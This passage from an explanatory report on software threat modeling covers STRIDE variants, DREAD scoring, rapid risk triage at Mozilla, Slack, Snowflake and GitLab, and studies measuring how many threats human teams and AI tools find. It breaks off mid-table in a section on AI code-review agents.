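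### Looking at interactions instead

Practitioners call the method described so far STRIDE per element. In another variant, STRIDE per interaction, the team considers a sender, a flow and a receiver together. The clinic's original diagram has four interactions, one for each flow. When a patient sends a cancellation to the booking program, the team might ask whether the sender is an impostor, and whether the clinic could later deny receiving the message.

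In *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, Sion, Wuyts and colleagues compare the same two approaches for finding privacy threats. They consider the element approach easier to adopt, but argue that it produces duplicates and relies more on the analyst's expertise, because it takes each element out of context. At the clinic, an analyst could list the same leak of appointment details under the database, the flow out of it and the reminder program.

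The interaction variant needs a larger table of categories, and Shostack's book calls it "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". Practitioners therefore tend to regard it as a method for experts, but the students in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment did not find it harder than the element variant. In the experiment, 45 master's students, most of them new to threat modeling and nearly all working in pairs, analyzed a home monitoring system with one variant or the other. Both groups found the analysis easy but tedious. Most pairs working by element disliked their method, while those working by interaction "quite liked" theirs.

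The two groups did not differ significantly in precision (the share of reported threats that are valid) or in valid threats found per hour. This does not show that the variants perform equally well, but without a significant difference on these measures, a team may as well choose the one it finds easier to use.

### Ranking the threats

A team that finds more threats than it can deal with at once has to decide which come first. Microsoft's early answer was DREAD, a scoring scheme that began with Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026). It has five factors:

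- *Damage potential*: how much harm an attack would do.
- *Reproducibility*: how reliably the attack works.
- *Exploitability*: how easy it is to carry out.
- *Affected users*: how many people it would hurt.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could find the weakness.

In the original version, a team scored each factor from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores. It might then decide to fix everything with an average above 6.5.

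Nobody had defined what DREAD's numbers meant. One person could rate a threat's damage a 6 and another a 7, and that difference could decide whether anyone fixed it. eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?* reports that LeBlanc, who helped to popularize the scheme, admitted that he could not tell a 6 from a 7 for discoverability. A later version had only three levels. Shostack objected in 2008 that DREAD made a judgment look like a calculation.

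Discoverability caused a further problem because it can change suddenly. Suppose a weakness scores 7 on the first four factors and 1 on discoverability, because the team thinks nobody will find it. The average is 5.8, so the team doesn't fix it. If a researcher then publishes the weakness, discoverability rises to 10 and the average to 7.6, although the software hasn't changed. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* adds that teams tend to underestimate how easily others will find flaws in their products.

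Microsoft also had separate rules for vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. A flaw could get a low DREAD score and still require a critical update under those rules. These conflicts happened repeatedly and led Microsoft to replace DREAD with the bug bar, its scale from critical to low.

Some people still use DREAD. One security specialist quoted by eSecurity Planet usually recommends it because a simple assessment is better than a complicated one that nobody finishes. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Shostack (2019) replied to someone whose colleagues got consistent scores from DREAD. He argued that the colleagues must have added something to it, such as examples of what counts as a 3 or a 7. Scores can therefore be useful, but only if a team first agrees on what they mean. The team also needs to estimate how much each fix would cost, which DREAD leaves out.

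### Checking the result

At the end, the team checks that its diagram matches the software it built, that it has considered every category the table assigns to each element, and that every threat has a mitigation. At Microsoft, individuals had to sign off that the model was accurate and included all the trust boundaries. Shostack recommends filing each threat in the system the team uses for ordinary bugs, so that someone has to deal with it.

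The number of threats also provides a rough check. In *Attack Trees*, Shostack tells readers to expect about five per element. His earlier formula counted six for each process, three for each flow, three and a half for each data store and two for each outside party, but he dropped it because the simpler rule gives "approximately the same answer". For the clinic, however, the formula gives 29.5 threats and the simpler rule gives 40, so a team that treated 40 as a target would have to pad its list.

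A threat model can pass all these checks and still miss serious threats. Hernan and colleagues point out that even if each component is safe on its own, nobody can show that the whole system is safe, and that threats often appear only when people connect two systems. Experiments are needed to measure how many threats teams miss in practice.

### Why Microsoft moved away from brainstorming

On Shostack's first day at Microsoft, in June 2006, his manager told him that threat modeling wasn't working and that he should fix it. The procedure gave good results when an expert such as Howard or LeBlanc was in the room, but without one it worked only some of the time. Shostack concluded that people had given thousands of novices techniques that suited experts.

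*The trouble with threat modeling* (Shostack, 2007) describes where engineers got stuck. In one early step, they had to list their product's assets, meaning the things worth protecting. An expert might be able to name a graphics library's assets, but most engineers had no idea what they were and could not tell whether they were allowed to skip the step. Words such as "repudiation" made them think that the process was for experts and that nobody expected them to do it well.

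They also did not know when to stop, because nobody had told them how much detail a diagram needed or how many threats to look for. Once they had a list of threats, they weren't sure what to do with it, and few colleagues asked to see it.

Some of the complexity came from many well-meaning people who had their own ideas of what threat modeling should include and added steps without considering the extra work. They added DREAD, for example, because it seemed obvious that the process needed a way to manage risk.

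Early teams simply sat in a room and asked how someone might attack the product. Osterman thought this was far better than nothing, but noted that developers tend to think about what customers want, and that a feature customers love can also give an attacker an easy way in. He often had to remind his own colleagues that checking a value on the user's computer is not enough.

Shostack found that even experts could not be sure that a brainstorming session had covered everything, or that a second session would produce the same results. The table of categories gave novices somewhere to start and everyone a way to see what they had left out. Microsoft also encouraged engineers to open security discussions by asking to see each other's threat models, which put some pressure on teams to have a good one.

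Microsoft kept some brainstorming in the process. In the short version that Shostack published in 2008, the team draws its diagram, then brainstorms threats and turns to STRIDE when it gets stuck. Hernan and colleagues reported finding a design problem nearly every time they used the structured method, but they had helped develop it and did not compare it with brainstorming. Shostack wrote that breaking the work into small steps with clear rules produces decent results without an expert, but that too many steps and rules make it a chore.

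## How do fast-moving software firms keep the review short?

Many fast-moving firms start with a short triage of every project to decide how much further review it needs, and they save the full review for projects that could do serious harm. Most projects can therefore skip most of the work. Microsoft's faster versions of the SDL instead kept every requirement and spread the work out.

Firms usually adopt it when their security specialists can no longer keep up. A security engineer at Snowflake, a cloud data company, describes this in *Appsec Development* (2021), a post on the site of Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools. At first, one person handled most of Snowflake's reviews in informal 30-minute meetings, often after programmers had started writing the code. Reviewers mostly gave their conclusions orally, and people forgot or misunderstood them. As the company grew, projects began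 waiting weeks for a review.

### Mozilla's half-hour assessment

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, does its triage in a meeting. In Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment*, a security analyst meets one or two people who know the service, such as its owner or lead engineer. Most meetings have two people, and Mozilla advises against more than four or five. The analyst books 60 minutes but plans to finish in 30. Mozilla considers it a failure if the first meeting runs past 60.

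The assessment covers a whole service, such as the system that stores Firefox users' accounts, rather than a single feature. It should first take place while the team is still designing the service. The team tries to bring a data flow diagram and a list of the data involved, and the meeting then follows a timetable:

1. *Names (1 minute).* The analyst writes down the service and its owner. If nobody is sure who the owner is, the analyst asks who would decide to switch the service off in an emergency.
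2. *How it works (5 minutes).* The owner explains the service, and the analyst restates the explanation until the owner agrees with it.
3. *Data (5 to 10 minutes).* They list every kind of data that the service stores, processes or can merely see, and label each one, for example as public or confidential.
4. *Worst cases (5 to 10 minutes).* They ask what would happen if all the data became public (confidentiality), if the data were wrong or misleading (integrity), and if the data or the service were unavailable (availability).
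5. *Recommendations (5 minutes).* They note possible improvements and rate how much each would help. The analyst assigns them to the owner.

These steps take 21 to 31 minutes in total, so the analyst has to cut some discussions short. People tend to jump ahead to defenses, and spending more than a minute on how to prevent a particular problem is a warning sign. So is spending more than 15 minutes on how the service works, in which case the owner may have to come back better prepared.

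For each worst case, they choose one of four levels of impact:

| Level | Effect on reputation | Time a small team loses | Time a large team, the whole company or the users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | Not much | Under 24 hours | Under 2 hours |
| MEDIUM | Emails, bug reports or social media messages | Under 2 days | Under 24 hours |
| HIGH | Coverage in the technical news | Under a week | Under 2 days |
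| MAXIMUM | Coverage in the mainstream news | A week or more | 2 days or more |

They also ask what each case would cost in money, but can skip this question if the answer is hard to work out.

The highest level in any of the cases becomes the rating for the whole service. If the clinic from the STRIDE example used this scale, an error that scrambled a few appointments and took the receptionists an hour to fix would be LOW. A leak of the patient list could reach the mainstream news, so it would be MAXIMUM, and so would the booking system as a whole.

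If any rating is HIGH or MAXIMUM, the analyst proposes a fuller threat model and a penetration test. Mozilla says the half-hour assessment is not a security review, but the team can add to the same document until it becomes a complete threat model.

*How rapid threat models inject more reality into tabletops* (Hui and Watkins, 2025) describes a fuller review that takes the form of a two-to-four-hour workshop instead of the usual two or three weeks. A small group examines one new feature or data flow, brainstorms threats and picks the three to five most plausible and worrying. Hui and Watkins, both consultants at Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, accept that this gives up thoroughness in order to cover more systems, and they still want the long version for high-risk systems.

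Mozilla's scale mainly measures harm to Mozilla. A leak that badly harmed a few people but got no press coverage might rate only MEDIUM, so a firm that copied the scale would need to add a question about harm to others.

### Why the meeting skips likelihood and defenses

Mozilla defines risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, but its rapid assessment deals almost entirely with impact, partly because impact is easier to judge and stays fairly stable unless the team redesigns the service or gives it new kinds of data. Likelihood can change overnight because researchers discover new vulnerabilities every day. Discussions of likelihood also tend to turn into long series of "what if" questions. The analyst does still ask whether anything bad has already happened.

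Mozilla estimates likelihood separately, using "likelihood indicators" from sources such as vulnerability scanners and bug statistics. Software combines these indicators with the impact ratings to show whether a service's risk is rising or falling.

The meeting skips existing defenses because listing them and judging how well they work takes too long. Skipping them also makes the triage safer. The clinic's team might say that a leak wouldn't matter because the database is encrypted, but nobody can check that claim in half an hour. Rating the leak as if the encryption might fail sends the system to a fuller review, where someone can check the encryption.

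Mozilla's older *Security/Risk management* page gives some support for concentrating on impact. The assessment then produced both impact and likelihood ratings, and Mozilla considered the impact ratings "fairly reliable and accurate". The likelihood ratings generally identified the worst cases, but a service rated low might face a higher likelihood of attack. Triage based on the likelihood ratings would therefore have been least reliable for deciding which services could safely skip further review. Mozilla gives no error rates.

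Reviewers still have to judge likelihood to some extent. Mozilla asks for a "reasonable" worst case, which rules out a city-sized asteroid or fires at four data centers in different places. The people in the meeting have to decide what counts as reasonable, and they may wrongly dismiss an unfamiliar danger as far-fetched.

### Questionnaires instead of meetings

Even half an hour with an analyst is too much if a company changes its software all day. Slack, a workplace messaging company, was releasing code about 100 times a day when it described its approach in *Moving Fast and Securing Things*, based on a 2017 talk. Its engineering staff was also growing faster than its product security team. Slack therefore built goSDL, a web questionnaire that developers could fill in without a security specialist.

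A developer started the process by typing a command in Slack, then answered questions about the feature's risks, such as whether it affected the code that checks who a user is. The answers produced an initial risk rating, which helped determine how closely the security team would be involved. The developer then selected the feature's components, such as a web application or a particular programming language, and goSDL made a checklist for them.

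The tool opened two tickets in Slack's task-tracking system, one with the developers' checklist and one to alert the security team to the new feature and its risk rating. Once the developers had ticked most of the items, the security team contacted them about the rest. Slack required developers to finish the checklist before launch.

On average, five to ten developers a day contacted Slack's security team, often before starting a feature. Slack also reported that outsiders were finding about the same number of valid bugs each month even though it was releasing more features. It took this as a sign of success but acknowledged that other factors were involved. Slack did not report waiting times or how often the questionnaire produced the wrong risk rating for a feature.

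Slack later released the tool for others to use. According to the instructions published with Slack's *goSDL*, teams should fill in the form in the middle of a project or near its end, much later than Mozilla holds its first meeting. By then, a design flaw may take a lot of work to fix. Slack archived the public code in November 2025, so nobody is updating that copy, but other companies can still read and adapt it.

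Snowflake adapted the idea. It had first tried to clear its backlog by teaching product teams to make their own STRIDE models. The backlog stopped growing, but each model took two to six hours, and engineers resented making them for obviously low-risk projects. Snowflake then wrote a short questionnaire and required a threat model only if the resulting risk rating was not low.

A project was high risk if it introduced new security controls, handled sensitive customer data or added outside software. Minor bug fixes, prototypes and tools for internal use were low risk. Treating a prototype as low risk makes sense if it cannot do harm until customers use it.

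The questionnaire reduced the number of threat models by about 30 percent, according to an informal estimate in the engineer's account for Semgrep. But even a five-minute form becomes a nuisance when an engineer has to fill it in 100 times. Snowflake added an even shorter step that let trivial changes, such as new tests or code comments, skip the rest of the process. It also began assessing whole projects before managers committed to a release date, so that a high rating would not disrupt the schedule.

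GitLab, which makes a software development platform, has drafted a more elaborate version, the *Security Review Framework*. It is still in a trial phase, and the company has not rolled it out. A product team starts with 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature handles customers' credentials or adds a new data store. If every answer is no, the team gets guidelines for doing its own check of the feature. Any yes leads to a second questionnaire from one or both of two security teams, depending on the subject.

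For the team that reviews software design, the second questionnaire adds up scores for five things: how sensitive the data is, how many people can reach the feature, how much the system's structure changes, how complex the work is and how much publicity is planned for the launch. The total ranges from 5 to 19. A feature that scores 12 or more is rated high or critical risk and goes into the security staff's queue. If the score is lower, the product team works through guidelines or a checklist and runs automated scans.

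GitLab's draft sets targets of ten days each for the design review, code review and final testing of a critical feature, and five days each for a high-risk one. GitLab calls these initial estimates. The days are counted only from the start of the next development cycle, and a team that asks for a review less than ten days before that start has to wait for the following cycle. The total wait could therefore be much longer than the target, and GitLab has not published any waiting times.

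Under GitLab's *Application Security Review Process*, a security engineer gives each feature in the queue a priority from 1 to 4, choosing the more urgent level if unsure. GitLab admits that many features, especially at level 4, will probably never get a full review. Teams do not have to wait for one, because GitLab treats reviews as "guardrails instead of a gate". This keeps development moving, but a feature can reach customers before anyone from the security team has looked at it.

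### Volunteers in product teams

Firms can also save security engineers' time by training people who already work on the product. Snowflake asked every team to provide at least one engineer as a "security partner", preferably someone senior and influential. Partners learned the basics of STRIDE and had to check their colleagues' risk assessments and threat models. Security engineers joined only when a project was high risk or a team asked for help.

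Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has a similar program of volunteers called Security Guardians. A Guardian encourages the team to start threat modeling early and checks its documents before they go to the central security team. This makes the specialists' work easier, but they still have to review every product before launch.

AWS reports that the program led to 22.5 percent fewer medium- or high-severity findings during security reviews and cut review time by about 26.9 percent. AWS does not explain how it calculated these figures or which teams it compared. Engineers who volunteer may belong to teams that already took security seriously and might have had quicker reviews anyway. AWS interprets the drop in findings as evidence that teams were fixing problems earlier, but it could also mean that reviewers looked less closely at work a Guardian had already checked.

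### Pre-approved components

A third approach is to review a component once and let many teams use it. Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, gives the example of checking whether a user has permission to do something. If every part of an application makes its own check, a reviewer has to read all the checks for every release. If a shared framework makes the check, the reviewer only has to examine the framework and any later changes to it.

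Google also uses this approach against cross-site scripting, a common attack in which someone runs their own code in another person's browser through a trusted website. Its frameworks stop programmers from writing the kinds of code that usually make the attack possible. According to Google's *Secure by Design*, hundreds of complex applications built on these frameworks have together averaged less than one report of the problem a year over three years. Products that use the frameworks can go through an automated launch review.

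Sometimes programmers need to do something that the framework forbids. Google told NIST, the US standards agency, that it lets them mark a section of code as exempt from the safety checks. Such sections are rare and an expert must review each one, so the experts can concentrate on code that departs from the approved pattern.

Netflix did something similar with a standard component, Wall-E, that handled security for its internal applications. Its engineers wrote that automatic setup and a simpler security review saved "days, if not weeks" on each application (quoted in Hasnain, 2021, *The Show Must Go On*). They did not say how much of the saving came from the review. Snowflake has also begun turning the mitigations from its threat models into reusable defaults, so that no team has to analyze the same problem twice.

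Components can only protect against the problems their designers had in mind. A perfectly secure messaging component would still deliver the clinic's reminder that names the cancer department. Even a team that builds entirely from approved components therefore needs someone to check how the product uses them.

### When triage gets it wrong

A project wrongly rated low risk gets no second look, which is the weak point of triage. Rating a safe project high risk does less damage, because the full review will show that it is safe and the firm loses only some time. Snowflake preferred to spend a few hours on an unnecessary threat model than to risk shipping a vulnerable product, so it wrote its first questionnaire to rate almost everything high risk.

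A wrong rating can be an honest mistake. The Firefox developers who added a new type of web link did not notice that they had created a trust boundary, and a questionnaire would have helped only if a question had made them think of it. A rushed team also has a reason to answer no when it is unsure. Snowflake tried to limit this problem by avoiding subjective questions, so that even someone without technical training could check the answers.

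The scoring method can also rate a sensitive tool too low. Suppose a GitLab team builds a new internal tool for looking up customers' personal data. Under the draft rules, it could score 4 for data, the highest possible, but only 1 for exposure because customers cannot reach it. With 2 for a modest change to the system, 3 for being new and 0 for publicity, the total is 10. That makes the tool medium risk, so the product team would review it alone. The draft flags features with the most sensitive data for a specialist review, but it lists that review only for high and critical risks. Mozilla's method avoids this problem because one severe worst case can give the whole service a high rating.

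Some firms have a partial safeguard. Slack's security team received a ticket for every feature that went through the questionnaire, including those with low ratings. At Snowflake, a security partner has to check each risk assessment, but nobody has to check a team's decision that a change has no security impact. AWS has the strongest safeguard of these firms because specialists review every product before launch, but this creates more work.

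None of these firms has published figures on how often its triage rates a project too low. They could find out by giving a full review to a random sample of low-rated projects, but none reports having done so. GitLab suggests comparing its priorities with the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders later report in each feature. That could reveal a pattern of mistakes, but only after the features have reached customers, and it would miss flaws that nobody reports.

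## How many of the real threats does a threat model find?

In the first study to measure this, student teams using STRIDE found an average of 36 percent of the threats on a reference list. About 81 percent of the threats they reported were valid, so they missed far more threats than they wrongly reported. Professionals in a later study reported nothing that was plainly wrong, but they too overlooked important threats. AI tools have done well on practice applications and less consistently on real code, and researchers have seldom counted the tools' false alarms.

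### The first measurement of STRIDE

When Scandariato and colleagues began their study, nobody had published figures on how well STRIDE worked. They observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analyzed an online newspaper publishing system used by journalists, editors, advertisers and subscribers. The design had no security features yet, so the students had to assume it had no login, no logs and no encrypted connections.

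The students had three lectures of two and a half hours each and a supervised four-hour session, then about ten days to finish the work at home. This was more training than most of Microsoft's own engineers got. The students used Microsoft's threat trees. The whole system was too large to analyze thoroughly in that time, so most teams picked a part of it, such as everything that subscribers and advertisers use.

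Two of the researchers marked the reports independently. To count as valid, a threat had to match an entry in the trees, apply to the system under the stated assumptions and come with a realistic description. The markers disagreed on fewer than 4 percent of the 260 threats.

The average team reported 21.1 valid threats and 4.9 wrong ones, and overlooked 38.7. It spent 25.1 person-hours on the task, about half on finding threats and half on writing them up. It found 1.8 valid threats an hour excluding the write-up, and 0.9 an hour including it.

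Individual teams differed widely from these averages. The best team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its analysis, while the worst found 8 of 60. Eight of the ten teams found less than 40 percent. The best team also reported 15 wrong threats, more than any other, so part of its success may have come from writing down more ideas. This is worthwhile if someone checks the list afterwards, because removing a wrong threat is probably easier than thinking of a missing one.

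Teams that put in more hours did not find more valid threats, and neither did teams with larger diagrams. With only ten teams, though, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. In a questionnaire, they typically rated drawing the diagram and assigning the threat categories as easy, and finding and documenting the threats as of normal difficulty. Conversations at the final exams gave the researchers the same impression, but they never asked the students directly how complete they thought their work was. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them, perhaps because they had a better idea of how much there was to find.

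Denial of service caused the most omissions. Teams missed almost three such threats for each one they found. In the two categories with the most omissions, denial of service and information disclosure, no single threat stood out as the one everybody missed. The researchers had the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the students, since the trees list 20 kinds of denial of service and 16 kinds of information disclosure. Repudiation, the category whose name had put off Microsoft's engineers, produced about as many wrong threats as valid ones. The students had often described an attack too vaguely or misread the assumptions.

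### What the recall figure means

Recall is the share of all valid threats that a team reports. Calculating it requires a complete list of those threats, which nobody has for a real system. As a substitute, Scandariato and colleagues used the most specific entries in Microsoft's threat trees, at the ends of the branches, and removed those that did not apply to the newspaper system. That left about 60 entries for most teams.

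A team got credit for an entry if it gave at least one example. At the clinic, for instance, a team that noticed someone could eavesdrop on the patient's booking request would not have had to repeat the threat for the other three data flows. If the researchers had required a separate threat for every affected element, the list would have averaged 214 threats. At the students' average pace, one analyst would have needed up to seven working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

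A recall of 0.36 therefore means that the average team covered 36 percent of a catalogue, but attackers might not have used the other 64 percent. Every entry also counts the same, so missing a way to slow the website down lowers a team's recall as much as missing a way to steal every subscriber's details. A team with low recall might still have found the threats that mattered most.

In another respect, the figure may be too high. The researchers counted only threats that matched an entry in the trees. A team's recall might be even lower if it were measured against everything that could go wrong, including dangers the trees leave out.

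The students also had the catalogue to work from, so to find the threats they missed, they only had to go through the entries and recognize which ones applied. A long checklist evidently does not ensure that people will consider everything on it.

In the third year, the researchers studied a later stage of development. Sixteen students in four teams first added login and permission controls to the newspaper system and then analyzed it. Their diagrams were more than three times as large.

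| Average per team | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Person-hours | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Valid threats per hour, before write-up | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The fall in valid threats per hour is not statistically significant, and four teams are too few to establish much. Only one expert marked the third-year reports. Still, nothing in the results suggests that recall improves once a design includes some security.

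In the third year, STRIDE may also have helped the teams write more complete security requirements, a benefit that recall does not measure. Before the STRIDE analysis, the researchers asked the teams to specify how the system should check who its users were and what they were allowed to do. All four teams neglected the first part and assumed that some kind of login would exist. After the analysis, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to check that they were dealing with the real newspaper. There was no comparison group, and the teams might well have done better on a second attempt without STRIDE.

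### Later experiments with students

In 2022, Mbaka and Tuma repeated a 2018 experiment by Tuma and Scandariato that compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction. In the original, 110 students in teams of three to five spent about four hours on the same home monitoring system. The 2022 participants worked in pairs and had about two hours.

| Average per team | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | 2022, per element | 2022, per interaction |
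|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Wrong threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hours | 3.5 | 3.95 | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Valid threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

Neither the 2018 study nor the 2022 replication found a significant difference between the variants in precision or in valid threats per hour. The 2018 study did find a significant difference in recall, but Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall in their replication, so they could not confirm it.

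The precision figures are higher than the average numbers of valid and wrong threats would imply, because the researchers calculated precision for each team and then averaged the results. This limits the effect of a few teams with very long lists. In 2022, three of the 22 teams produced 120 of the 230 wrong threats. At least one team in each group filled in many threat categories without describing any attack, although teams had been warned against this in training. The markers automatically counted these entries as wrong.

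Precision in the three studies ranges from 0.40 to 0.81, and differences in study conditions may explain much of that range. The students in the newspaper study had ten days, and about half of their course grade depended on project work. In the 2022 study, the students had a single session, and their performance did not affect their grade. The marking was also strict, because a threat without a description or a statement of its assumptions counted as wrong. A firm cannot simply use one of these figures to estimate its own precision.

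Productivity varies less between the studies when it is measured per person-hour. The 2018 and 2022 figures count an hour of teamwork as one hour, however many people took part, while the newspaper study added up every member's hours. Dividing the 2022 figures by two gives about 1.3 and 1.8 valid threats per person-hour. The 2018 teams found between 0.7 and 1.5, depending on their size, and the newspaper teams found 0.9, including time spent on the write-up. One valid threat per person-hour is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for a beginner.

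### What professionals do differently

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues studied seven practitioners from the automotive industry as they analyzed a phone app that downloads software updates and installs them on a vehicle's electronic control units. The practitioners had three hours of training, then two three-hour working sessions. Each team included a discussion leader, a security expert and someone who knew the system well.

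One team had three members and used STRIDE per element, in which people list all the threats before deciding which matter. The other team had four members, including a trainee, and used a variant called eSTRIDE, in which people consider risk first. This second team first identified the most valuable assets in the system and what kind of protection they needed. They then followed those assets through the diagram and ignored threats to anything less important.

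| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Valid threats | 12 | 13 |
| High-priority | 4 | 8 |
| Medium-priority | 2 | 1 |
| Low-priority | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong threats | 0 | 0 |
| Threats too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Valid threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

Neither team reported a clearly wrong threat, so Tuma and colleagues give both a precision of 1. But that figure excludes the 15 vague threats, such as "The phone can be hacked", for which the STRIDE team had not worked out how an attack might happen. Counting those as wrong would reduce the STRIDE team's precision to 0.44, close to that of the students in 2022, whose markers did penalize missing descriptions. The eSTRIDE team had discussed eight of the 15 and decided that the attacks were not feasible. It properly described another, which turned out to be high-priority.

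Tuma and colleagues did not measure recall, but comparing the two teams' lists gives an upper limit. Together the teams found 19 valid threats, only six of which were on both lists. The STRIDE team therefore found at most 63 percent of the valid threats and the eSTRIDE team at most 68 percent. The STRIDE team found four high-priority threats, at most half of the total, and the eSTRIDE team found all four as well. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early, so lack of time does not explain what it missed.

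The comparison between the methods is weaker evidence. One team had an extra member, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in how the teams worked together may have mattered more than the methods. Tuma had also helped develop eSTRIDE. *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2021) reports a second industrial case study and again concludes that eSTRIDE can produce twice as many high-priority threats in the same time. A team with only a few hours has good reason to try starting with its most valuable assets, but should expect to miss some smaller threats. The eSTRIDE team skipped some valid threats that the other team found, though none were high-priority.

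The clearest difference between the students and the professionals is that every group of students reported some wrong threats, while the professionals reported only valid or vague ones. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, mention another study in which 25 practitioners using a different method also produced very accurate results. They add that experts tend to spread their attention more evenly over the six STRIDE categories. Novices report mostly tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, which may be partly because the STRIDE method assigns those three categories to more kinds of element.

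The professionals' rates work out at 1.0 and 0.65 valid threats per person-hour, similar to the students' or a little lower. However, the professionals analyzed a different system, and the eSTRIDE team in particular discussed in detail whether each attack was feasible. None of these studies gave students and professionals the same task, so experience is only one possible explanation for the differences.

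### Do diagrams and chatbots help people judge threats?

Once a team has a list of possible threats, someone has to decide which ones are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) tested whether extra material helps people decide. In a pilot, 41 master's students read about two common development tasks: updating code on GitHub and deploying a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. For each task, they had to tell five real threats from five invented ones.

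One of the invented threats was that an outsider without any privileges could add code to the GitHub repository. The repository's owners can set rules that prevent this, although the threat sounds plausible.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group had a data flow diagram, one could consult GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI chatbot model), one had both, and one had neither.

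| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Invented threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgments (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students who used the model recognized more of the real threats but also accepted more of the invented ones. Overall, those who had only the model did barely better than those with no help. Students with both aids did worst, only slightly better than guessing. All the students who used GPT-3.5 accepted its first answer. Most of them knew little about security, so they may have been unable to challenge it.

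Each group had only about ten students, and current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5. Mbaka and Tuma ran the pilot to prepare for an experiment with practitioners, so its results are preliminary.

Final results are available only for diagrams. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, asked 98 students in two countries to sort real threats from invented ones. Some had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which the parts of a system exchange messages. Adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference to these students' judgments, although they considered it more useful.

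The experiment suggests that a reviewer who is only checking a list of threats may not need two kinds of diagram. Data flow diagrams could still help people come up with threats, which the experiment did not test because the students received a finished list.

### AI tools that write threat models

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, found a way to measure recall without a catalogue of threats. They used two applications deliberately built with security flaws for people to practice on. AzureGoat, which runs on Microsoft's cloud, has seven known flaws. Vulnerable Bank has 63, including ten in its AI customer support.

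The researchers compared Microsoft's free Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules to a data flow diagram, with their own tool, ThreMoLIA. ThreMoLIA gives the diagram to a language model, GPT-5, along with STRIDE and several other lists of known threats. For each known flaw, an expert then checked whether the tool had listed at least one threat that described the flaw or the condition that made it possible.

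| Application | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, basic run | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Vulnerable Bank | 35 of 63 | 46 of 63 | 58 of 63 |
| Total | 39 of 70 (56%) | 53 of 70 (76%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |

For its best result on Vulnerable Bank, ThreMoLIA also had project documentation, and the researchers merged the threats from two configurations. The basic run is therefore the fairer comparison with Microsoft's tool, and ThreMoLIA still did better. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the AI customer support. Excluding those, it found 39 of 60, compared with 55 of 60 for ThreMoLIA's best result.

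The extra documentation raised the Vulnerable Bank score from 46 to 54 in one configuration and to 52 in another, and merging the lists from both brought it to 58. A team using such a tool should probably run it more than once and combine the lists.

The researchers did not count false alarms. ThreMoLIA uses a language model to remove threats that appear invented, and the researchers treated the rest as valid even if they matched no known flaw, because there is no limit to what could go wrong. That is reasonable, but it means a tool could score 100 percent by listing every imaginable threat. GPT-5's training data may also have included these public applications, so the researchers renamed them to reduce the risk that it would recognize them.

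The 93 percent is not comparable with the students' 36 percent. The students had to cover a catalogue of possible threats, while ThreMoLIA had to anticipate flaws that somebody had built into an application. No human team attempted ThreMoLIA's task.

Two other works give some idea of the false alarms. In *Auspex* (2025), which describes an AI tool of the same name, six of eight experts considered the tool's threats realistic for the systems they were modeling. The main exception was a platform for running other applications, a kind of system the tool's developers had not had in mind. The experts also saw little need to change the STRIDE categories the tool had assigned. *Applicability and Validity of AI-Driven Threat Modelling Tools* (Bakka, 2025) found that some tools listed assets the real system did not have. It concluded that the tools were useful as assistants but not ready to be used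 on their own.

There is little research on such tools so far. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of language models in software security from 2024 to mid-2026, and only three concerned threat modeling and security planning. The review found little evidence from industry, and the studies used such varied tasks and measures that their results are hard to compare.

### AI agents that review code

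The best test on real flaws is of code review, which comes after threat modeling. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested AI agents on security flaws from the code of Airbnb, where they work. Outside researchers, hired testers or Airbnb's own engineers had reported each flaw, and the company had since fixed it. The agents reviewed the code without seeing the reports or being told whether it contained a flaw.

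Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave the agents two tasks. For 40 flaws, an agent reviewed the code change that introduced the flaw, as it would before a release. For 49, it searched the code as it stood just before the fix. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, read the agent's findings and judged whether acting on them would have largely solved the known problem.

| Model | Found when reviewing the change | Found when searching existing code |
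|---|---|---|
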